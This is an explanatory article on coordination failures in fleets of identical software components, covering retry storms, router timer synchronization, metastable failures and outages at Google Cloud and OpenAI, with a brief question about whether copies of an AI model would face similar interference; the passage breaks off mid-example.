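# Emergent coordination failures in large fleets of identical software components

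## Fleets of identical programs, and how they can fail without an attacker

A fleet is a large group of machines or processes that run the same software and do the same job. Most big online services run on fleets. When someone types a query into a search engine, any one of perhaps thousands of interchangeable copies of a program can answer it. The engineers who run Google's services describe jobs that consist of up to thousands of identical tasks, where each task is one running copy of a program.

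Operators run many copies of a program because a single process usually can't handle all the traffic and because hardware breaks. In one Google cluster, thousands of machines fail in a typical year, so any machine's work has to be able to move to another. Google's engineers give the example of an invented service that looks up words in Shakespeare. They expect a peak of 3,470 queries a second, and one copy handles about 100, so the service needs 35 copies. They run at least 37, because one copy may be down for an update when another breaks.

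None of this strictly requires the copies to be identical, but operators make them identical because it saves work. O'Reilly's *Immutable Infrastructure and SRE* describes a common method, in which engineers build one frozen image of the software, start every instance from it, and replace running instances instead of altering them. This reduces the number of things that can vary and makes parts easy to swap. It also gives every copy the same timers, settings and response to an error.

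*Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), by engineers at Amazon, credits the safeguards in the public cloud with preventing or softening the vast majority of failures. But some outages still happen, and a few of them have no obvious cause. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson, Charapko and colleagues drew on a decade of running very large systems to identify a class of failures that can occur with "no hardware failures, configuration errors or software bugs". These failures had caused widespread outages at large internet companies, lasting from minutes to hours. The root cause was often a feature that engineers had added to make the system faster or more reliable.

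Computer scientists sometimes call such trouble emergent. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul uses the word for behavior of a whole system that is not easy to predict from the behavior of its components. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby asks whether these failures are really emergent or just unexpected. He thinks they are probably just unexpected, but still sees some use in treating them as a separate kind of failure. He compares them to phantom traffic jams, which are a property of the road and can't be found by inspecting any single car.

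### One server and a thousand clients

The program that sends a request is the client, and the program that answers it is the server. Many programs are both, since a server often has to query another server before it can reply. For example, 1,000 clients running the same code might share one server that can handle up to 100 requests a second, which is its capacity. If each client sends one request every 20 seconds, the fleet sends 50 requests a second, or half the server's capacity. If the requests arrive evenly spread, every client gets its answer almost at once.

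Requests that arrive while the server is busy wait in a queue, and this server takes them in order of arrival. A request with 300 others ahead of it waits three seconds.

A waiting client ties up memory and connections on both its own machine and the server, so programmers set a timeout, after which the client treats the request as failed. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as one request in a thousand, and setting the timeout to the time within which the server answers the other 999. In the example, the timeout is five seconds, so a request with more than 500 others ahead of it will fail even if the server is healthy.

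After a timeout, the client usually retries, meaning it sends the request again. This is generally sensible, because most failures are brief or partial and a second attempt often succeeds. The clients here retry as soon as a request times out and keep retrying until they get an answer. Well-run services are more careful, but plenty of real software has behaved this way.

The last term is goodput, which Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* distinguishes from throughput. Throughput is all the requests per second that clients send to the server. Goodput is the part that the server answers without error and soon enough for the client to use. In the example, both are 50 a second on a quiet day. Goodput falls below throughput once the queue grows long, because the server usually cannot tell that a client has timed out, so it does the work anyway and sends an answer that no client is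 waiting for. The server then logs a success where the client recorded an error, so an operator who watches only the server may see a machine that is busy and apparently fine.

The server's capacity in this example stays at 100 whatever happens, which is optimistic. Yanacek points out that a real machine under overload spends more and more of its time switching between tasks and gets slower.

### Three ways for many copies to fail together

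The simplest way for a fleet to fail is through a shared defect. If the server sends every client a reply with an empty field, and the client code can't handle empty fields, all 1,000 clients crash. Each would have crashed even if it had been the only one running. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The best-known recent case is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows machines around the world in July 2024.

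Copies can also fail because they act at the same time. If every client's timer fires at 0, 20 and 40 seconds past each minute, the average load is still 50 requests a second, but the requests arrive in bursts of 1,000. Ignoring retries, the server answers the first 500 within five seconds, and the other 500 time out. The server wastes another five seconds processing those, then sits idle for ten seconds until the next burst, so half of all requests fail even though the server is idle half the time.

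Engineers call such a rush a thundering herd. Amazon found that clients tend to run regular jobs in the first few seconds of a minute, or just after midnight for daily jobs, and that the resulting spikes are short enough for averaged measurements to hide them. When its engineers worked with clients to spread the jobs out, the same work needed less server capacity. A related problem is the race condition, a defect in which the result depends on the order in which overlapping actions finish.

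The copies can also fail by reacting to one another in a loop. In the earlier example where clients send at evenly spread moments, suppose retries are switched back on and the server stops for ten seconds, then recovers fully. By then 500 clients have sent a request, and 250 of them have timed out and sent a second one, so 750 requests are waiting. The server starts with the oldest, which have expired. While it works through those, the ones behind them expire too, and their clients retry. Within 20 seconds of the original stop, all 1,000 clients are stuck retrying, each sending a request every five seconds instead of every 20. That makes 200 requests a second against a capacity of 100. The queue keeps growing and the server reaches every request too late, so goodput stays at zero.

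The original fault lasted ten seconds and is over, but it started a retry storm, in which overload causes retries and the retries sustain the overload. It's hard to identify a broken component, because the server answers requests in order, as designed, and each client behaves as a sensible programmer would want if it were the only client. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls faults of this kind "sins of composition", in which each component's response to a shock is meant to stabilize that component but destabilizes the others. Amazon calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success, and adds that there is almost no way to coordinate the right number of retries across all clients.

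We can separate these cases fairly well by asking whether the same copies, with the same code, could have succeeded by acting at different times. If the synchronized timers had spread the 1,000 requests over the 20 seconds, every request would have been answered. In the retry storm, the queue would have emptied if the clients had stayed silent for ten seconds after the server returned. No change in timing would have helped with the empty field. So only simultaneous action and feedback loops are coordination failures in the strict sense. A shared defect produces correlated failures, which need different remedies.

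On June 12, 2025, a large part of Google Cloud went down in an outage that began with a shared defect. According to Google's incident report, quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), Google had added new code to Service Control, a program that checks requests against policies and quotas, and had released it region by region as a precaution. The gradual release did not expose the defect, because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release. A later change of that kind contained blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control went into a crash loop in every region.

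The outage continued in some of the larger regions after the defect was repaired. According to the recovery section of Google's report, reposted by a customer, Ventrata, the restarting copies of Service Control in those regions all read the same database table and overloaded it, which Google called a "herd effect". The program lacked randomized exponential backoff, a rule that makes each copy wait longer, and for a partly random time, before it tries again. In one region, us-central-1, full recovery took up to about two hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited the rate at which new copies started and sent traffic to other databases. Google does not explicitly describe a feedback loop, but the missing backoff suggests one, because copies that fail to read an overloaded table and immediately try again help to keep it overloaded. If so, the outage had all three ingredients, and interference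 between the copies prolonged it in those regions after a bug had started it.

### Friction, and the question about AI copies

People who work in large groups also get in each other's way, and the classic name for this is friction, a term from the Prussian soldier Carl von Clausewitz. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he writes in *On War*, because small difficulties, each too minor to mention, accumulate and make a real army fall short of its plan. He argues that a battalion is made up of individuals, even though it looks like a single machine, and that the least important of them can cause a delay. Danger and exhaustion add to the difficulties. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces the idea to a letter of 1806, in which Clausewitz complained that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Watts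 sorts friction into eight sources, including danger, exertion, bad information, chance and the enemy's independent will. The most relevant here is friction in the narrow sense, the resistance that arises inside one's own forces from interactions among their many men and machines.

One might argue that little of this friction would remain in a workforce of AI copies, meaning many running instances of one AI model with the same weights. The copies would not tire, their shared training would keep them from bringing different habits and doctrines to a job, and they need not compete for promotion as officers do. Watts gives this argument some support, because he holds that every source of friction on his list comes down to things that affect the ability of human beings to think clearly and act effectively.

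The 1,000 clients in the example were not tired, frightened or jealous of one another, yet their goodput still fell to zero. Being identical did not prevent the failure, and in the case of the timers it was a good part of the cause. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (Gardner, 2024) makes the related point that new military sensors, networks and autonomous systems seem to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others, and may introduce new kinds.

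The clients, however, were very simple programs. Each followed a fixed rule about when to send and when to send again, and nothing in its code could represent the other 999. An AI copy might realize that many other copies are about to do the same thing, and hold back. It is unclear whether that would be enough, since the copies may all reach the same conclusion and hold back together. The question is therefore whether AI copies would still get in each other's way without rivalry, fatigue or differences in training, and whether they could foresee the problem and avoid it.

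## How separate machines fall into step and act all at once

The 1,000 clients in the earlier example had timers that fired together from the start. Machines can also start at different times and fall into step later, with no signal to coordinate them. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) explains how this can happen to routers, which forward data between networks.

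Each router sends its neighbors a routing message at regular intervals, such as every 30 or 120 seconds, so that they have current information about which destinations they can reach. Floyd and Jacobson call it "simply wrong" to assume, as network designers usually did, that separate machines with separate timers would spread these messages evenly over time.

### Routers that drifted into step

In 1988, two researchers were watching the routers on their laboratory's network. Each router sent a message every 120 seconds, and within hours of a restart after a failure, they were all sending at the same time.

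Four years later they investigated lost data on the internet by sending runs of 1,000 test packets, about one a second, from Berkeley and other sites. On every run to Harvard or MIT, at least 3% of the packets disappeared, whatever the time of day, and the losses came in bunches 90 seconds apart. The cause was the core routers of NEARnet, an academic network in New England, which processed large routing updates every 90 seconds and could not forward anything else while they did so. A live audio broadcast of a workshop in December 1992 had similar gaps. Every 30 seconds, 50 to 85% of the audio packets went missing for several seconds, and a common routing protocol had a default update interval of 30 seconds.

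The conference version of the paper, Floyd and Jacobson (1993), blamed the NEARnet losses on synchronized routers. The 1994 version withdraws the claim, saying "there is no direct evidence" of a link between synchronization and the losses. A large update could block a router even if no other router sent one at that moment. So the 1988 observation is good evidence that routers fall into step, but the damage this did to other traffic remained a suspicion.

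To explain the 1988 observation, Floyd and Jacobson built a simple model. Each router's timer runs for an average of 121 seconds, varying at random by up to 0.1 seconds either way because no computer runs perfectly evenly. When the timer fires, the router spends 0.11 seconds preparing and sending its message, then restarts the timer. Processing a message from another router also takes 0.11 seconds, a figure the researchers estimated rather than measured. If such a message arrives while the router is busy with its own, the router finishes both jobs before restarting the timer.

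The routers therefore affect one another only through an occasional delay of a fraction of a second. Researchers call such a slight link "weak coupling", and it is enough to synchronize many physical systems. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks on the same wall synchronized, because each slightly shook the wall.

Suppose router A's timer fires exactly at noon and router B's fires 0.05 seconds later. A needs 0.11 seconds for its own message and another 0.11 for B's, so it restarts its timer 0.22 seconds after noon. B has been processing A's message since noon and must then finish its own, so it restarts its timer at the same moment. The two timers now run together, and the same thing happens in the next round unless the random variation makes them fire more than 0.11 seconds apart. Floyd and Jacobson call a group of routers whose timers restart together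 a cluster.

Suppose a third router, C, fires half a second after A. On its own, C completes a cycle in an average of 121.11 seconds. A and B average about 121.19 seconds, according to the paper's formula, because each has to process two messages before it restarts its timer. The pair therefore fires about 0.08 seconds later relative to C each round. If the pair stays together for about four rounds, C's timer will fire while A and B are still busy. All three routers then have three messages to process, and they all restart their timers 0.33 seconds after the first timer fired.

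The more routers a cluster contains, the longer its cycle and the faster it runs into others. A cluster of three gains about 0.17 seconds a round on a lone router, and a cluster of ten gains about 0.9. Large clusters are also harder to break up. A router escapes only if its timer fires more than 0.11 seconds before all the others, which gives it time to restart the timer before their messages arrive. For a cluster of *i* routers, the chance of this in any one round is roughly

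(1 − *Tc*/2*Tr*)^*i*

where *Tc* is the processing time and *Tr* is the largest random variation. With the values above, this comes to about 20% for a pair, 9% for a cluster of three and one in 3,000 for a cluster of ten.

In a simulation of 20 routers that started at scattered times, small clusters formed and broke up for most of a day. Then one cluster grew large enough to absorb the other routers, until all 20 were sending together. A second run with the same settings but different random numbers never produced a cluster larger than five routers in the same period.

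### The abrupt change, and how much randomness prevents it

The researchers then varied the amount of randomness and ran the simulation for up to 115 days of simulated time. The results of single runs, mostly as labeled in the 1993 version, were:

| Random variation, either way | Routers at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | Scattered | In step after 17 hours |
| 0.11 seconds | Scattered | In step after about 11 days |
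| 0.15 seconds | Scattered | Never in step |
| 0.25 seconds | In step | Still in step at the end |
| 0.28 seconds | In step | Broken up after 7 days |
| 0.31 seconds | In step | Broken up after 10 hours |

Breaking up a synchronized network takes more randomness than keeping an unsynchronized one from synchronizing. At levels of randomness between these two thresholds, a network can stay for months in whichever state it started in. This matters because ordinary events can synchronize routers. A power failure can restart them all at once. Under some protocols, a router that loses a link sends an update immediately, its neighbors immediately send updates in response, and this wave of updates can synchronize the routers' timers.

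The number of routers also has a surprisingly sudden effect. Floyd and Jacobson studied it with a Markov chain, a mathematical model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Here the state is the size of the largest cluster, which can grow or shrink by one router per round. The model gives the average time *f* for a scattered network to synchronize fully and the average time *g* for a synchronized one to scatter again. The network is then in step for roughly *g*/(*f* + *g*) of the time.

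Small changes in the settings can alter these times from minutes to thousands of years. One time is therefore usually far longer than the other, so the network is either nearly always in step or nearly always scattered. The switch between these two conditions comes at nine routers when the random variation is 0.11 seconds, and at 22 when it is 0.3 seconds. Adding a single router can move a network from one condition to the other.

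Those exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The Markov chain's times were two or three times longer than those in the simulations, and its inventors describe it as "explanatory rather than predictive". They also point out that, because the transition is abrupt, tests on a few routers may reveal nothing about the behavior of a large number.

Floyd and Jacobson found that preventing synchronization takes a lot of randomness compared with the tiny delays that cause it. Over a wide range of settings, random variation of at least ten times the time needed to process a routing message breaks up clusters quickly. Varying each wait by up to half the timer's period, which in this model means choosing it at random from about 60 to 180 seconds, should prevent synchronization altogether. Routers at the research center Xerox PARC took about 0.3 seconds to process a routing message, and they calculated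 that the routers' timers needed at least one second of random variation.

Designers could instead make each router restart its timer when it fires, before doing any work. The delays would then not affect when the next message is sent, so this mechanism could no longer synchronize the routers. But routers that happened to start together would stay together indefinitely, because nothing would separate them.

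The model also suggests that similarity among the machines contributes to synchronization. In a ring of routers, each has two neighbors, so all of them process the same number of messages and have cycles of the same length. Once synchronized, a ring with little randomness tends to stay that way. In a star, where one central router is connected to four others, the central router processes four messages and the others process one each. Its cycle is therefore about a third of a second longer, and this difference soon breaks the synchronization. A fleet whose copies all have the same timer and workload lacks this protection.

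Floyd and Jacobson studied only one way for timers to interact, and some real routers already used timers that did not fit their model. They still expected synchronization to recur, because a change that fixes one case may well create another. They thought designers had to deliberately remove the synchronization that tends to arise naturally.

### Shared events and thundering herds

In most thundering herds, the machines synchronize because they all respond to the same event. This works even if the machines don't influence one another's timers, and it is much faster than synchronizing that way.

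Clocks are the most familiar case. By the early 1990s, measurements showed peaks in network traffic on the hour and half-hour, and several users were fetching the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour. Developers still commonly schedule automatic jobs for convenient times such as midnight, which concentrates the load, according to the *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* from GitHub, a service on which programmers store and test code. GitHub therefore lets developers request a daily job without choosing a time. Its *Schedule Syntax* describes how the system assigns a time such as 5:43 a.m., calculated from the location of the job's file.

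Scheduled jobs can also delay unrelated work. On January 20, 2026, according to GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026), a change in the pattern of scheduled jobs overloaded a shared part of the system for over an hour, and jobs that people had started by hand had to wait. At its worst, the incident affected about 23% of runs, with an average delay of 11 minutes. GitHub does not specify whether too many jobs were scheduled for the same time, so this may have been a herd or just a larger total load.

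A second kind of event is the loss of a cached answer. A cache keeps copies of recent answers so that clients don't have to query a slower database. The lecture notes *6.824 2015 Lecture 16* (2015) describe how this can go wrong at Facebook. When one client updates a popular item, the cache deletes its old copy. Many other clients then request the item, find it missing, and all query the database. This may overload a database that was adequate while the cache answered nearly all the requests.

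The third is a mass restart. In an early version of Sprite, a research operating system, each client contacted a shared file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, a number of clients began recovery together and used the same timeouts, which substantially delayed the recovery.

Suppose 10,000 machines restart within one second, and each has to read its settings from a database that can answer 500 requests a second. The database receives 20 times as many requests in that second as it can answer. If the machines give up after five seconds, about 2,500 get their settings and 7,500 fail. If the restarts are spread evenly over ten minutes, the same requests arrive at about 17 a second and use about 3% of the database's capacity, but the last machine starts ten minutes after the first.

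### Google Cloud, June 12, 2025

In the Google Cloud outage described earlier, the shared event was a software defect. Google had released the defective code on May 29, two weeks before it did any harm. In its incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google acknowledged that the code did not handle errors properly and that engineers had not put it behind a feature flag. A feature flag is a switch that lets engineers turn on a new feature for a few projects at a time. Google believes that a flag would have exposed the defect before it reached customers.

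The policy change with the blank fields came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12. The new code tried to use data that did not exist, which caused the crash loop, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025). Because Service Control has to approve requests before other Google services act on them, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace began to receive errors.

Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code came with an emergency off switch, which Google calls a "red-button", and the engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. The smaller regions began to recover first.

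In us-central1, one of the larger regions, removing the cause of the crashes let many copies of Service Control start at about the same time, which set off the herd effect on their shared database table. In its first summary, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google said that most regions recovered within two hours but that us-central1 took much longer. GitLab, another customer, logged in its *Incident Review* that every region except us-central1 had recovered by 20:00 and that us-central1 was still in trouble 20 minutes later.

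Google has not published the number of copies or the capacity of the table. But all the regions had the same defect and received the same repair, so region size is a likely reason for the difference, since a region with more copies produces a bigger rush when they restart. Engineers limited new copies by hand, which did some of what the missing backoff would have done automatically.

Google's public status page also depended on the systems that had failed, so the first notice of the outage went up about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m. Pacific time, more than seven hours after the policy change. Google promised to check all its systems for randomized backoff, and to copy global data in stages so that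 engineers have time to catch a bad change.

### OpenAI, December 11, 2024

Six months earlier, a tool meant to improve reliability had taken down all of OpenAI's services. OpenAI runs its programs on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. In each cluster, servers called the control plane handle administration, while the other machines, called nodes, do the work customers see. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that engineers had added a telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, to get a clearer view of the control plane.

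The new service caused every node to send demanding requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If that work rose in direct proportion to cluster size, a cluster with ten times as many nodes would put a hundred times the load on its control plane. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the trouble appeared only above a certain size. Its engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the service would use on the nodes, but not its effect on the control plane. In most of the large clusters, thousands of nodes sent these requests at the same time and the control plane failed.

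Customers didn't notice at once. The nodes can keep working without the control plane for a while, but programs need it to look up one another's addresses. Each node had a cache of recent addresses, so programs kept running while the engineers continued to install the telemetry service elsewhere. Over the next 20 minutes the cached addresses expired. Programs began to fail, and the lookups that the caches had been handling went to the address servers, which put still more load on the control plane.

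OpenAI's alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and its engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, just as the first customers were affected. To remove the telemetry service, they needed the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept their commands. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane, and giving it more servers, all in parallel. The first cluster recovered at 4:36.

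It is unclear whether the nodes would have succeeded in the first part of this outage if they had sent their requests at different times. OpenAI does not report how often they sent requests, so the total may have been too much for the largest clusters either way. Timing was more clearly a problem in a second rush during the recovery, when many services in some clusters tried to download what they needed at the same moment and reached the limits on those resources. Engineers had to intervene by hand again. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m., more than four hours after the engineers had found the cause.

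## Retry storms and failures that outlast their cause

In the opening example, the server stopped for ten seconds and recovered fully, but the 1,000 clients kept retrying and got no answers. Bronson and colleagues named this kind of event a metastable failure. It starts with a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a brief loss of capacity, and a feedback loop keeps it going after the trigger is gone.

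Physicists already used the word "metastable". *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of over-saturated water vapor, which can remain a gas for a long time and then condense quickly when a rare event disturbs it. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, recommended the paper by Bronson and colleagues to anyone who builds or runs large systems, but thought it "overstates its case for novelty", because specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Software engineers had also seen them, and used names such as "death spiral" and "persistent congestion". The main contribution of the paper by Bronson and colleagues was a single framework for failures that look quite different from one another.

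### Stable, vulnerable and metastable states

In this framework, a system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover by itself from any temporary overload. At a higher load it is vulnerable. It still answers every request on an ordinary day, but a large enough trigger can push it into the metastable failure state, where it stays overloaded, with very low goodput, until someone intervenes.

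Operators run their systems in the vulnerable state most of the time because it is much cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

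For a retry storm, we can work out where the vulnerable range begins. Suppose a server has a capacity of *C* requests a second, and clients retry each request up to *k* times, so that they send it at most 1 + *k* times in total. If clients make *L* new requests a second, the server receives at most (1 + *k*)*L*. As long as this is less than *C*, the server can keep up even when every client uses all its retries. The queue shrinks, answers start arriving before the timeout again, and the retries stop. The system is therefore stable when

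*L* < *C*/(1 + *k*)

and vulnerable when *L* is between *C*/(1 + *k*) and *C*.

Bronson and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 queries a second and an application that retries each failed query once. Because retries can double the load, the system is safe only below 150 queries a second. At 200 queries a second, the database has a third of its capacity to spare and looks healthy. But if an interruption makes every query time out, the application sends 400 a second, and the backlog grows even after the interruption ends.

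Each further retry lowers the safe limit, to 100 queries a second with two retries and 75 with three. With no cap on retries, no load is safe. The 1,000 clients in the opening example also had no cap, but each waited for an answer before making a new request. A stuck client therefore sent a request every five seconds instead of every 20, which at most quadrupled the load. The server could handle 100 requests a second, enough for the retries of 500 stuck clients, so a fleet of 400 would have recovered from the same ten-second stop without help.

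Retries multiply when a request passes through several layers of programs, each of which calls the next and retries up to *k* times if the call fails. The top layer makes up to 1 + *k* attempts, and each of those causes up to 1 + *k* attempts at the next layer. After *d* layers, the load at the bottom can be (1 + *k*)^*d* times the load at the top. With three retries at each of four layers, one request from a user can become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 requests to the database. A database that can handle 300 requests a second would then be certain to recover only if users made no more than about one request a second. Three retries might seem reasonable to the engineers of any one layer, who may not know what the others have chosen.

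### Loops that add load and loops that cut capacity

Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures, and found that retries were only one of the loops that sustained them. Some loops add work, while others make the system slower at doing the work it already has. A trigger can likewise either add load or remove capacity, which gives four types:

| Trigger | Loop adds load | Loop cuts capacity |
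|---|---|---|
| Burst of load | A surge of users, sustained by retries | A load test at Twitter, sustained by memory cleanup |
| Loss of capacity | A slowed database, sustained by retries | An emptied cache that cannot refill |

A single failure can involve more than one type of trigger or loop. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues extend the formula for the safe limit to

*C*/(*wL* × *wC*)

where *wL* is the most that the loop can multiply the load and *wC* is the most that it can divide the capacity. If retries can double the load on a server and overload can halve its speed, the server is certain to recover only when its normal load is below a quarter of its capacity.

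Above the safe limit, whether a system recovers depends on the size and length of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested this on MongoDB, a widely used database, with three copies running on separate machines. A client program inserted about 6,200 records a second, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then removed most of the main machine's processing power for about ten seconds.

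The database recovered soon after a 78% cut ended. After an 80% cut, it was still failing when the experiment ended several minutes later. By then the client was making about 20,000 attempts a second, and goodput had fallen by about 90%, to 600 a second. The database did recover from an 80% cut when the cut lasted nine seconds instead of ten, or when the client sent about 30% fewer requests. Only one experiment was reported for each setting, so the exact border between recovery and lasting failure is uncertain, but it seems to be narrow.

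According to the researchers, retries begin only after the first timeouts and then build up, so a trigger that ends early enough leaves the system with less work than it can handle. For example, a database that can handle 300 queries a second and is receiving 200 can tolerate a 50% increase in load. It recovers if the trigger ends before retries have added that much.

#### Memory cleanup at Twitter

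Twitter's failure involved a feedback loop that reduced capacity. Many programs periodically pause to find and free memory they no longer need, a process called garbage collection. During a load test on a busy day, requests piled up in the queue of one of Twitter's core services. Each waiting request took up memory, so the service spent more time on garbage collection and less on handling requests, which made the queue longer.

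The share of successful requests began to fall at the peak of the test, about 48 minutes into the record. Engineers reduced the load at 83 minutes and again at 106. After the second cut, the load was more than 20% lower than before the peak, but the queue was still over 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The service recovered only when they restarted it.

These measurements from Twitter show only a correlation between queue length and garbage collection. To test whether one causes the other, Huang and colleagues wrote a small program that only used and released memory, and paused it for short periods. At high request rates, even a brief pause led to a lasting failure, and giving the program more memory made it less vulnerable. This is fairly strong evidence that the loop exists, although the test program was much simpler than Twitter's service.

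#### A cache that cannot refill

A look-aside cache can fail without retries. When an item is missing from the cache, the application must fetch it from the database and put a copy in the cache. The Facebook case in the previous section involved one missing item, which the first response from the database would replace.

When most of the cache is empty, it can fail to refill. Nearly all requests go to the database, which becomes so slow that they time out. The application doesn't store answers to requests that have timed out, so the cache stays empty and the next requests also go to the database. The number of user requests hasn't changed, and the cache machines may be working perfectly.

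Huang and colleagues reproduced this with a database of 34.6 million entries by deleting the most popular items from its cache. They counted a run as a metastable failure if the system had not recovered within an hour. At low request rates, the system recovered even from the loss of the whole cache. At higher rates, smaller losses caused lasting failures. Raising the timeout from one second to two made the system less vulnerable because more of the slow answers reached the cache. With a longer timeout, however, clients also take longer to notice a real fault.

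At the same request rate, a system whose cache normally answered 95% of requests could survive a greater cache loss than one whose cache answered 80%, because a few very popular items made up more of its traffic and could be replaced quickly. But the better cache also let operators run the system at much higher request rates, where it was vulnerable.

In all these cases, fixing the trigger is not enough once the loop sustains itself. Operators have to reduce the load below the safe limit or raise that limit, for example by adding machines or allowing fewer retries. Huang and colleagues point out that engineers who don't understand the loop have trouble judging how much load to remove, which makes outages longer.

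### Predicting the failure before it happens

Bronson and colleagues say metastable failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. In their paper, a company vice president pleads for someone to predict the next one instead of explaining the last one. Ordinary tests don't help much, because a failure may appear only with a particular combination of load, timeout, queue size and trigger, and testing every combination on a real service would take far too long.

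*Analyzing metastable failures* proposes using fast, rough models to decide which slower tests are worth running. The fastest is a Markov chain, the kind of model that Floyd and Jacobson used for their routers. Its state is the number of requests at the server and the number waiting for a retry. A program can map in milliseconds which way the system is likely to move from each state. Engineers then check the interesting settings in a simulator, which takes minutes. Next they use an emulator, which is a real service that pauses instead of doing any work, and finally they stress-test the actual service.

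The paper's worked example is a server that can handle up to 10 requests a second. Clients send it five requests a second, wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. Each request can become six, so the safe limit is 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second, and the server is vulnerable even though it is idle half the time. In the simulation, the load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns to five for half an hour.

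The server recovered when its queue had room for only 35 requests, but never recovered when it had room for 150. The server needs about 3.5 seconds to work through 35 requests, so any request that gets into the short queue will probably get an answer before its timeout, and the server rejects the rest. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so the requests at the back expire and the server wastes time on them. An engineer might well have chosen the longer queue to avoid turning customers away.

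The map for this server shows a tipping point at about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 waiting for a retry. Beyond it, the system will probably get stuck.

Alvaro and colleagues developed the mathematics behind a Markov model of such failures. Their main example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds and retry up to three times. After a 200-second burst of 20 requests a second, the simulated queue was still full ten minutes later. The model predicted a quick recovery if the operator limited new requests to eight a second, and a simulation confirmed it.

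Eight requests a second is well above this server's safe limit of 2.5. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every request uses all its retries, so staying below the limit guarantees recovery, but the formula is a poor guide to what will usually happen. The Markov model is more useful because it accounts for the queue size and the timeout.

It also gives a precise definition of metastability. Suppose the system has a few resting states, such as "queue empty" and "queue full". Starting from one of them, let *p* be the chance that the system reaches another resting state before it returns to the first, taking the largest such chance. Starting from any other state, let *q* be the chance that the system reaches a resting state before it returns to where it started, taking the smallest such chance. The system is metastable if

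*N* × *p*/*q*

is much smaller than 1, where *N* is the number of states. This means that the system quickly falls into one of the resting states and hardly ever moves between them.

By this definition, a plain queue without retries is never metastable. If requests arrive more slowly than the server answers them, a full queue empties in a time proportional to its length. If they arrive faster, the queue stays full. With retries, both outcomes are possible over a range of settings, and which one occurs depends on the system's history. In the main example, this range runs from about 9 to 10.5 new requests a second. Below it, the server always recovers fairly soon, and above it, the server always ends up overloaded.

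In the model, even a metastable server eventually recovers, when enough requests happen to arrive late or finish early. But for two servers in a row, with settings inspired by a real service, the researchers calculated that the system would take around ten million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle.

The system in this model gets stuck even though nothing synchronizes the clients, since requests arrive at random times and clients retry at an average rate. Random delays prevent the bursts described in the previous section, but they do not by themselves prevent a retry storm, which depends on how much the clients send in total.

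The Markov model replaces individual timers and retry counts with averages, and its results can differ considerably from the simulator's until researchers adjust it. For the main example, it fit best when they set the timeout to 10.5 seconds instead of the actual nine. After the burst in the worked example, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher in the emulator than in the simulator, which the researchers had not yet explained. They had simulated at most three connected services. Even so, they report that the models let them find and reproduce these failures at Amazon within hours instead of weeks.

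### Parts that stabilize themselves and upset each other

A model of one kind of failure can't show what to look for in systems that might fail differently. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general pattern. They represented a system as a network of queues and tracked only the amount of work in each.

In a simple model of a retry storm, a server handles three requests per round and its queue holds ten. When more than four are waiting, some time out, and clients send up to three copies per round. If a burst fills the queue, the server removes three requests each round and the clients add three copies, so the queue stays full even if no new requests arrive. The model exaggerates the effect because it does not track which copies belong to requests the server has already answered. A real client would usually stop retrying once it had an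 answer.

The researchers proved that a system of this kind can be metastable only if it contains a feedback loop. But many harmless systems also contain feedback loops. Even a plain queue has one, because its length in each round depends on its length in the previous round, so engineers needed a way to tell which loops are dangerous.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to the "sins of composition" mentioned earlier, in which each component stabilizes itself but destabilizes another. They demonstrate this with a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and a program, the retrier, that represents all the clients. Thirty new requests arrive each step. The retrier keeps a list of unanswered requests and sends another copy of each one every four steps until it gets an answer.

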